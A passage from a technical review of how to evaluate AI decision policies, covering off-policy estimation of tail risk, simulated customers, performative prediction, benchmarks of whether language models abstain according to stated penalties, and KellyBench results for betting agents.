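where *w* is the weight π/β, and calculate the mean, variance and CVaR from this one curve. The new refund policy's worst 10% consists of its 8% of invalid payments and 2% of handovers. Its 10% CVaR is therefore (0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 4)/0.1 = 32.8, while the old policy's is 7.6. An evaluator who estimated only the mean would report a gain of 6.3 points per request and miss the much worse tail.

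The estimate of 32.8 is based on only ten invalid payments. It would have been 24.2 if the log had contained seven, and 40 if it had contained thirteen. CVaR estimates already rely on a small part of the data, and off-policy evaluation makes this worse when the new policy's bad outcomes follow actions that the old policy avoided. If the old policy was careful, the log will contain few records of the actions that an evaluator most needs to check.

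Huang and colleagues prove error bounds that reflect both problems. The bound on the curve grows with the weights, and the bound for CVaR is 1/α times the bound for the mean. For the refund policies, a million logged requests would limit the error to about 0.8 points for the mean and 7.6 for the 10% CVaR, at 95% confidence. These are worst-case bounds, so typical errors would be smaller. In one of their experiments, a doubly robust version needed about a tenth as much data as plain weighting, but in another it did worse on small samples because its model was poor.

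The estimated probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, if the old policy had paid 110 requests instead of 100, 11 of them invalid, the weighted shares would total 108%. Huang and colleagues build their curve from the worst outcome up and cap it at 1, which removes some of the best outcomes. Capping a curve of losses that starts from the smallest would instead remove some of the largest losses, lowering the estimated share of invalid payments from 8.8% to 1.0%.

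Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend the approach to runs with many steps, where the weights multiply as in the previous section. To get confidence bounds, they:

1. choose several values of the total return and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a return at or below each one;
2. join the intervals into a band around the whole curve, using the fact that a cumulative probability can't decrease;
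3. find the most pessimistic and most optimistic curves inside the band and calculate the mean, quantiles or CVaR of each.

All the resulting bounds hold simultaneously at the chosen confidence level because they come from the same band. In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, the bounds for variance and CVaR needed more data than those for the median. The method also works if the old policy used information that the log omits, provided the log includes the exact action probabilities. An automated agent can record these probabilities, but a loan officer usually can't.

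The main limitation is that the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Newer methods estimate the return distribution by regression. *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends a standard method for estimating average returns to whole distributions and tests the extended method on Atari games. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that its method can estimate the full distribution with the sample size that conventional methods need for the mean alone. However, regression still has to extrapolate for actions that the log rarely or never contains.

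### Grading the estimators

In practice, companies often use off-policy estimates to choose a few policies for a live trial. A bad estimator can then cause harm by putting bad policies into the trial, even if the best policy wins in the end. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose grading an estimator by the *k* policies it ranks highest:

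$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{value of the best of the } k \text{ policies} - \text{value of the old policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the } k \text{ policies' values}}$$

The name comes from a ratio that investors use to compare a portfolio's return with its volatility. Suppose the old policy has a value of 5 and *k* is 3. One estimator selects policies with true values of 10, 9 and 8, and another selects policies with true values of 10, 3 and 2. Both find the same best policy, but the first estimator scores 6.1 and the second scores 1.4. Kiyohara and colleagues construct a similar case in which two estimators tie on squared error, rank correlation and regret (the shortfall from the best available policy), although only one of them selects harmful policies.

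They also compared estimators on seven control tasks, with ten random seeds each. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 runs, from the best by squared error in 42, and from the best by regret in 59. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, an estimator that did well on both squared error and regret became the worst by SharpeRatio once the trial included more than three policies.

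The ratio penalizes good surprises because standard deviation, like variance, counts deviations in both directions. Replacing the policy worth 10 in the first selection with one worth 20 would lower the score from 6.1 to 2.8. In another of the paper's examples, the ratio ranks a random estimator above a cautious one when the old policy is already very good, which is when choosing at random risks the largest loss. The ratio also uses only each policy's average value, so it ignores the tail of outcomes within each policy. An evaluator concerned about harm during the trial could report the value and CVaR of the worst policy selected.

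### Logs of language model agents

The weighting problem is extreme for language model agents because they choose among a vast number of possible texts at every step. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights for whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four sets of agent tasks. Plain importance sampling tended to reverse the true rankings, with an average correlation of −0.61 between its rankings and the true ones.

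Their alternative, ADWM, learns a model of the environment from the log. The new agent chooses an action, the learned model generates what the agent would observe next, and this repeats until the run ends. ADWM's average rank correlation was 0.82. But most comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they took random actions, from never to always. Telling these apart is easier than choosing between two competent agents. The researchers also tested only rankings, so the results don't show whether ADWM could check a policy against a fixed limit on loss.

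Estimating outcomes is difficult partly because the evaluator must decide which actions count as the same. An agent can approve a refund in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues for reasoning about high-level features of actions instead of individual tokens. For a refund agent, the natural feature would be the amount paid, although using only the amount loses information if the wording affects what the customer does next.

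An evaluator who can restore the environment can avoid some of these problems by returning to a logged decision and trying another action. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this for agents that search for evidence, using the replays to correct a model's predictions. It lists three requirements: the restored state must be exact, the log must record the probability of selecting each decision for replay, and the researchers must freeze the predictor before they collect the outcomes used to judge it.

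### What a simulator has to declare

A simulator can estimate the results of actions that nobody has taken, but its estimates depend on its assumptions. Duffey requires evaluators to report the simulated dynamics, the interfaces (such as tools and human approvals), and what the simulator leaves out. They should also report how they calibrated it and how the results change with its main parameters. When comparing policies, they should use the same run length, tool access and oversight rules for each and, if possible, the same random events.

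The two-policy example shows why sensitivity analysis matters. Duffey's 200,000 runs gave a 95% interval of 7.70% to 7.92% for the aggressive policy's violation probability. That interval assumes the chance of entering the bad state is exactly 2% per step. If an evaluator had estimated the 2% from 3,100 real steps, the true value could plausibly be between 1.5% and 2.5%, which would put the violation probability between 5.9% and 9.6%. More simulated runs would narrow the original interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from estimating the 2%.

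Duffey tests a simulator's calibration by checking whether it reproduces known operating conditions and failures. An evaluator could run the old policy in the simulator and compare the results with its real log, including how often each kind of serious failure occurs. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since the new policy may reach situations that the old one never did. Duffey suggests treating results from a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under the stated assumptions. This seems too generous, since a simulator that makes failures too rare would produce bounds that are too low.

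### Simulated customers

For agents that talk to people, the simulated user may be the least reliable part of the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

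An agent's measured success rate also depends on the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate went from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tested 18 of the tasks with people. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% on the hardest tasks, because an agent that fails a task five times may still succeed on the sixth. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and results with simulated customers were less accurate predictors of its success with the first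 group.

These studies measured success rates, not severe losses. Cooperative simulated customers probably distort estimates of severe losses even more, since confused or angry customers create the situations in which an agent is most likely to make a serious mistake. Asking a model to act more like a real customer may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it, some behaviours became more realistic, but the simulated customers matched people less closely overall. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

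The automatic scoring can also be wrong. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it scored as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### When deployment changes the cases

Even a perfect log describes the world under the old policy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. **Performative prediction**, a field that *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces to work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, studies models that alter the data they are meant to predict. For a policy, the distribution of cases *D* depends on which policy is deployed:

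$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D(\pi)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(x,a)]$$

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the choice of actions, but leaves the cases as they were under the old policy.

Suppose dishonest customers notice how readily the refund agent pays. The share of invalid claims is 10% when the agent pays nothing, and rises by 3 percentage points for every extra 10% of claims it pays. The agent can't tell valid claims from invalid ones, and sends the claims it doesn't pay to a human.

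| Share of claims paid | Share of claims that are invalid | Average utility of a payment | Average utility per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +5.0 | −4.00 |
| 10% | 13% | +3.5 | −3.25 |
| 30% | 19% | +0.5 | −2.65 |
| 60% | 28% | −4.0 | −4.00 |
| 100% | 40% | −10.0 | −10.00 |

With a log from a policy that paid 10%, an evaluator would estimate that paying everything is worth +3.5 per request, when the true figure is −10. If the operator then retrained the agent on the new data, the agent would stop paying altogether, invalid claims would fall back to 10%, and the cycle would start again.

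The cycle could stop at 60%, because paying and handing over are then equally good and the agent has no reason to change. This is performative stability, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point where predictions are calibrated against the outcomes of acting on them. The agent's forecast that 28% of claims are invalid would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy would be no better than passing every request to a human, while the best policy pays 30%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions influence the data, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

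If the evaluator can assume that changes of this kind shift no cumulative probability by more than ε, Chandak and colleagues allow for them by widening the band around the outcome distribution by ε. This loosens the bounds on tail measures considerably. If ε is five percentage points, the whole worst 5% of outcomes could consist of the largest possible loss, so the upper bound on 5% CVaR equals that loss and is uninformative.

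Raising the payment rate gradually would be more informative. An operator that tried 10% and then 20% would see invalid claims rise from 13% to 16%, and could stop to investigate before paying every claim. The rise may take time to appear, though, because customers first have to notice the policy change.

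## Testing whether a model's decisions respond to the stakes

Calibration's guarantee to a decision maker holds only if the system acts on its own forecasts. An evaluator can check this for a language model without a log or a simulator. The evaluator tells the model the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, repeats the questions with several penalties for wrong answers, and compares the model's choices with the decision threshold. The threshold λ/(1 + λ) rises with the penalty λ, so a model that maximizes its expected score should answer fewer questions at higher penalties.

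### Comparing choices with stated confidence

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval, a test of this kind that uses three measures. One is **policy consistency**, the share of questions on which the model's decision to answer or abstain matches the one its stated confidence implies.

**Regret** is the expected utility that a decision gives up, calculated from the model's own confidence *c*. Suppose λ is 9, so the threshold τ is 0.9, and the model answers a question with a stated confidence of 0.7. By its own estimate, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 and abstaining is worth 0, so its regret is 2. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a **normalized regret** of 0.2, which is the distance between the confidence and the threshold:

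$$\text{normalized regret} = \begin{cases} |c - \tau| & \text{if the decision differs from the one } c \text{ implies} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

**Normalized utility** is the model's actual average score divided by 1 + λ. For a model that answers every question, it equals accuracy minus the threshold. If such a model is right 40% of the time, it gets 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 when λ is 9, while a model that always abstains gets 0.

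Policy consistency and regret are both calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate. A model that answers everything and always claims to be certain therefore has perfect policy consistency and no regret, however often it is wrong.

Another check uses only the model's choices to answer or abstain, not its stated confidence. If a model follows the threshold and its beliefs don't change with the threshold, raising it can only turn answers into abstentions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, therefore counts the questions that a model declines at one threshold but answers at a higher one. A model that always answers or always abstains also passes this check, so passing is necessary but not sufficient for following the threshold.

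### RiskEval

Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. The prompt gave the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or "ABSTAIN". The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, with 128 questions at each penalty.

The models rarely abstained, and their abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. A second prompt with instructions to use confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

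The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. For the last column, the researchers ignored the model's own decision and accepted an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold.

| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | Normalized regret | Normalized utility | With threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
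| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Imposing the threshold helped every model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, the models' confidence was also poorly calibrated on these questions, with ECE ranging from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. Even with the threshold imposed, every model scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. To score −0.462, Gemini-2.5-Flash must have claimed at least 91% confidence on at least nearly half of the questions. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, probably because the threshold made it abstain on almost every question.

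The table also shows why regret is misleading on its own. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest regret of the ten models because it was so confident that, by its own estimate, answering was usually the right choice or close to it. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret but scored better than Qwen3-Next-Think.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were right more often and most were better calibrated. Averaged over all penalties, Gemini-3-Flash had an ECE of 0.06, and imposing the threshold raised its normalized utility from 0.366 to 0.386. The gain was small because ignoring the stakes does little harm when a model is usually right.

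Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from the estimate it actually uses. Such a difference would affect the measures of policy consistency and regret, but not the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

RiskEval leaves the model to work out the threshold from the penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* into "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. In their preferred version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so the threshold is *t* itself. This creates the same incentive as the earlier penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). For example, a reward of 0.75 for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 3.

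They tried the rule on four frontier models with 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the score when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with safeguard |
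|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the stated rule. A developer who chooses between model versions by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. This is the main reason Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored.

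The third and fourth columns of numbers use the same questions and scoring, and differ only in whether the model was given the scoring rule. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was given the rule, so it responded to the stakes to some extent. All four models also abstained more at higher thresholds. But they still answered too often at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where all four scored below 0, the score for never answering.

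Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, but a score alone can't show whether a model overestimated its chances of being right or estimated them well and ignored the threshold. They acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. This is less of a problem for an agent, because its operator can put the payoffs in its instructions.

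### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model may abstain more because of how the instruction is worded, regardless of the threshold. Moon separates the effect of the wording from that of the threshold by giving Kalai and colleagues' rule with and without one extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The main tests use 500 short factual questions and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training.

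| Mean abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who included the line and tested only one threshold would have concluded that these models were very cautious.

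Abstention can't rise much from 93%, but Moon also tested larger and other open models. In four of them, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased it by at most 3.4 points.

Without the line, a model's decisions violated the monotonicity check on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. Random variation in the decisions or beliefs that shift with the stated threshold could explain some of these reversals. With the line, decisions violated the check on at most 7.6% of questions, so the flat abstention rate could come from a model that follows the rule but thinks it has less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question. The final version of OLMo 3 would have to believe this about 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those, it was right 32% of the time, so the belief would be reasonable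 on average but a poor guide to individual questions. Calibrated estimates derived from the models' own judgments would have let them answer 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, with 71% accuracy.

Moon next supplied the probability, to test whether the models could at least apply a threshold to it. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 70%, a model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037, compared with 0.18 when the prompt contained no question or answer. Two of the four model families gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which may explain part of the difference.

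Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with supplied probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. So a model that chooses sensibly between gambles with known odds, like those in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, may still fail to respond to the stakes when it has to estimate the odds itself.

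### Wording and penalties

Moon's models were very sensitive to wording. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention from 20% to 9%. Telling the models they could say "I don't know", without giving any threshold, raised it to 55%. According to Moon, *I-CALM* found that abstention depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that whether the prompt offers a reward matters more than the size of the reward.

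Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar pattern in commercial models. They removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only good choice, and looked at questions each model had reliably answered correctly with that option present. The table shows how often two of the models still picked a wrong option.

| | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, no mention that all options may be wrong |
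|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |

Changing the penalty had almost no effect, while warning the model that there might be no valid option cut its errors by about half or more. The penalty result is weaker evidence of indifference to stakes than RiskEval provides. A right answer was worth 4 points in the main setting, and if that stayed fixed, the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of only 0.11 to 0.33. A model that is wrongly sure of an option should make the same choice at all three penalties.

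Evaluators also have to decide what counts as abstaining. Without the extra line, Moon's grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, but over a third of these had no explicit abstention in the first sentence. For one additional model, the abstention rate was 20% when the grader judged the content and 1% when the rule required an explicit statement at the start. Published abstention rates are hard to compare unless each is reported with its counting rule.

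### Evidence that confidence affects abstention

A model can use its confidence when deciding whether to answer and still apply the wrong threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. A 0.1 rise in its earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

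To test whether confidence causes the decision, they steered another model, Gemma 3 27B, much as Angell and colleagues did, by adding or subtracting the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

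This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention, although the result is partly built into the experiment's design. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The change they added may therefore represent a direct preference for answering as well as a belief about being right.

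In the last experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its decisions about as much as its confidence did. But it applied the threshold badly. With *c* as its confidence in percent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

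$$T_{50} \approx 1.8\,c - 98$$

A model that followed the instruction would have *T*₅₀ = *c*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. It was too cautious here, whereas the models in RiskEval were too willing to answer.

The choice of models and prompts also made an effect more likely to be found. Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option. Gemma barely responded to the threshold prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their results show that these models can use confidence to follow a threshold, at least roughly, but not that they will do so with whatever prompt an operator writes.

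A model can also abstain selectively without responding to the stakes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions. In all 16 combinations, the model abstained more often on questions it had previously got wrong than on those it had got right. This selectivity is useful, but a model could show it without changing how often it answers when the penalty for a wrong answer changes.

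Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement among these studies. Kalai and colleagues used the larger models from each developer, while RiskEval included many smaller and cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-nano, and Moon's main models were smaller still. On a related set of factual questions, Moon's four finished models, like the frontier models, scored lower at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining. But unlike the frontier models, none of them abstained detectably more at the higher threshold.

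### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator who doesn't trust a model to apply a threshold can apply it in ordinary code. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and is asked separately whether its answer is true. Questions with known answers are used to convert this second response into a calibrated probability, and the code releases the answer only if that probability exceeds the threshold.

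| Threshold | Answered: "I abstain" line | Answered: external threshold | Gain: "I abstain" line | Gain: external threshold | Gain: perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

Gains are measured relative to always abstaining, which earns *t* per question. Perfect selection means answering exactly the questions the model gets right. The external threshold guarantees that the model never answers more questions as the threshold rises, but its benefit was clear only at a threshold of 0.5. At higher thresholds, both methods captured very little of the possible gain, because the models' judgments of their own answers weren't good enough.

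The method also relies on calibration questions that resemble the real ones. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included more obscure subjects, it answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining.

Training the model to follow the threshold had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Training another version on four thresholds largely fixed this, and the share of questions that violated the monotonicity check fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. But at a threshold of 0.75, both versions went from answering 5% of questions or fewer to answering over 90% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. An evaluator should therefore vary irrelevant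 parts of the prompt as well as the penalty.

Some newer systems, called decision models, are designed to let the user set the threshold. They return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) compared four of them with six ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to identify which legal holding a court had cited a case for, and the correct answer was "none of these" in 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

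| | Picked a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (most cautious language model) | 37.8% | Under 8% |

Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks than Gemini on the 1,670 items, but between 660 and 960 more unnecessary abstentions on the other items. Counting only these two errors, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation is worse than roughly five to seven and a half unnecessary abstentions. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that ratio for legal research. None of the models was told how serious mistakes would be, so the test measures how cautious they are by default.

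### Guessing rates of current models

The most widely reported figures on guessing also measure default behaviour. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

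The firm's results from autumn 2026 still differ widely between leading models. It published the first three in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and the last in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*:

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
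| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate in one of Artificial Analysis's rankings, at 1%. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%.

Whether a high guessing rate is bad depends on the model's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake. Suppose one model answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, or 20.7% of all questions. Another answers 55% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, or 1.8% of all questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, the first model scores higher only when the penalty is below about 0.53 points. At a penalty of 9, the first averages −1.21 per question and the second +0.39. The first could close much of that gap by guessing less when the penalty is high, but its guessing rate at a single setting doesn't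 show whether it would.

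## Testing agents on long series of linked bets

In the tests of guessing and abstaining, a wrong answer doesn't affect what the model can earn on the next question. But when an agent trades or bets from a single bankroll, each loss leaves it with less to stake on the next bet, and losing the whole bankroll ends the series. The agent therefore has to decide how much to stake as well as whether to bet.

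### How much to stake

Suppose an agent wins a bet with probability *p*, and a win pays *r* for each unit staked. If the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its wealth, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *rf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series these factors multiply together, so growth depends on their average logarithm:

$$g(f) = p\log(1+rf) + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

Growth is highest where the derivative is zero:

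$$\frac{pr}{1+rf} = \frac{1-p}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f^* = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{r}$$

This is the **Kelly criterion**, which John Kelly published in 1956. The numerator is the expected profit per unit staked, so an agent that expects no profit should stake nothing. The criterion maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes it an example of the curved utility functions described earlier for trading off the mean against the tail.

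With a 55% chance of winning at even odds (*r* = 1), the best stake is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of wealth. The table shows results after 100 such bets, with wealth as a multiple of the starting amount. Typical wealth is the median, which comes from winning exactly 55 bets.

| Share staked each time | Mean wealth | Typical wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.65 | 1.46 | 76% |
| 10% | 2.70 | 1.65 | 69% |
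| 20% | 7.24 | 0.99 | 46% |
| 30% | 19.2 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 100% | 13,781 | 0 | Almost none |

At a 30% stake, each bet raises expected wealth by 3%, but typical wealth shrinks by about 1.6% per bet. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the agent doesn't win often enough to make up for this. More than half of the mean of 19.2 comes from the 0.3% of series with at least 69 wins. An evaluator who ran five series would probably see none of those series.

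The agent's forecast of 55% is perfectly calibrated in every row. Yet at a 30% stake, an agent that started with £1,000 would typically have only a penny left after about 710 bets. If utility equals wealth, the best response to the forecast is to stake everything, as in the last row, because that gives the highest expected wealth.

### What an overestimated edge costs

An agent that follows the Kelly criterion but thinks its chance of winning is 65% when it is 55% will stake 30%, as in the losing row of the table. If it overestimates its chance by only five percentage points, it will stake 20% and its typical wealth will barely change.

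*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of betting agents, gives a more general formula. Let *p*\* be the true probabilities, *q* the ones implied by the odds, and *p* the agent's beliefs. If the odds are fair and the agent spreads its whole wealth over the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs, then

$$\text{growth} = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. At even odds, putting 65% of wealth on a win and 35% on a loss is the same as staking 30% on a win. For the overconfident agent, the two terms are 0.0050 and 0.0212, which gives the same shrinkage of 1.6% per bet.

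The right-hand side also equals the market's expected log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) minus the agent's. Under these conditions, the agent's growth rate is exactly its advantage over the market on a proper scoring rule, so it earns nothing from good forecasts if the market's are equally good.

Many bettors protect themselves against overconfidence by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. If the agent that believes it has a 65% chance of winning staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, it would bet 7.5% of its wealth, and its typical wealth would grow by 0.47% per bet. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used fractional stakes and blended his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets.

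### A season of football betting

In KellyBench, an agent bets its way through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which has 120 matchdays. It starts with £220 and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has match records going back to 1993, detailed player statistics from 2008 onwards, and a computing environment in which to build forecasting models. After each matchday it receives the new results. The reward is the change in log wealth, so over the season the rewards add up to

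$$R = \log\frac{\text{final wealth}}{\text{starting wealth}}$$

Other tests, such as StockBench and AI-Trader, have models trade shares and cryptocurrencies. Grady and colleagues chose football because it offers many similar bets, and because simulating a financial market offline would require a dated record of the news that didn't reveal later events.

Five models ran five times each. The last column compares the models' log loss with the market's on the bets the models placed. Positive values mean the market's probabilities were better.

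| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | +0.080 |

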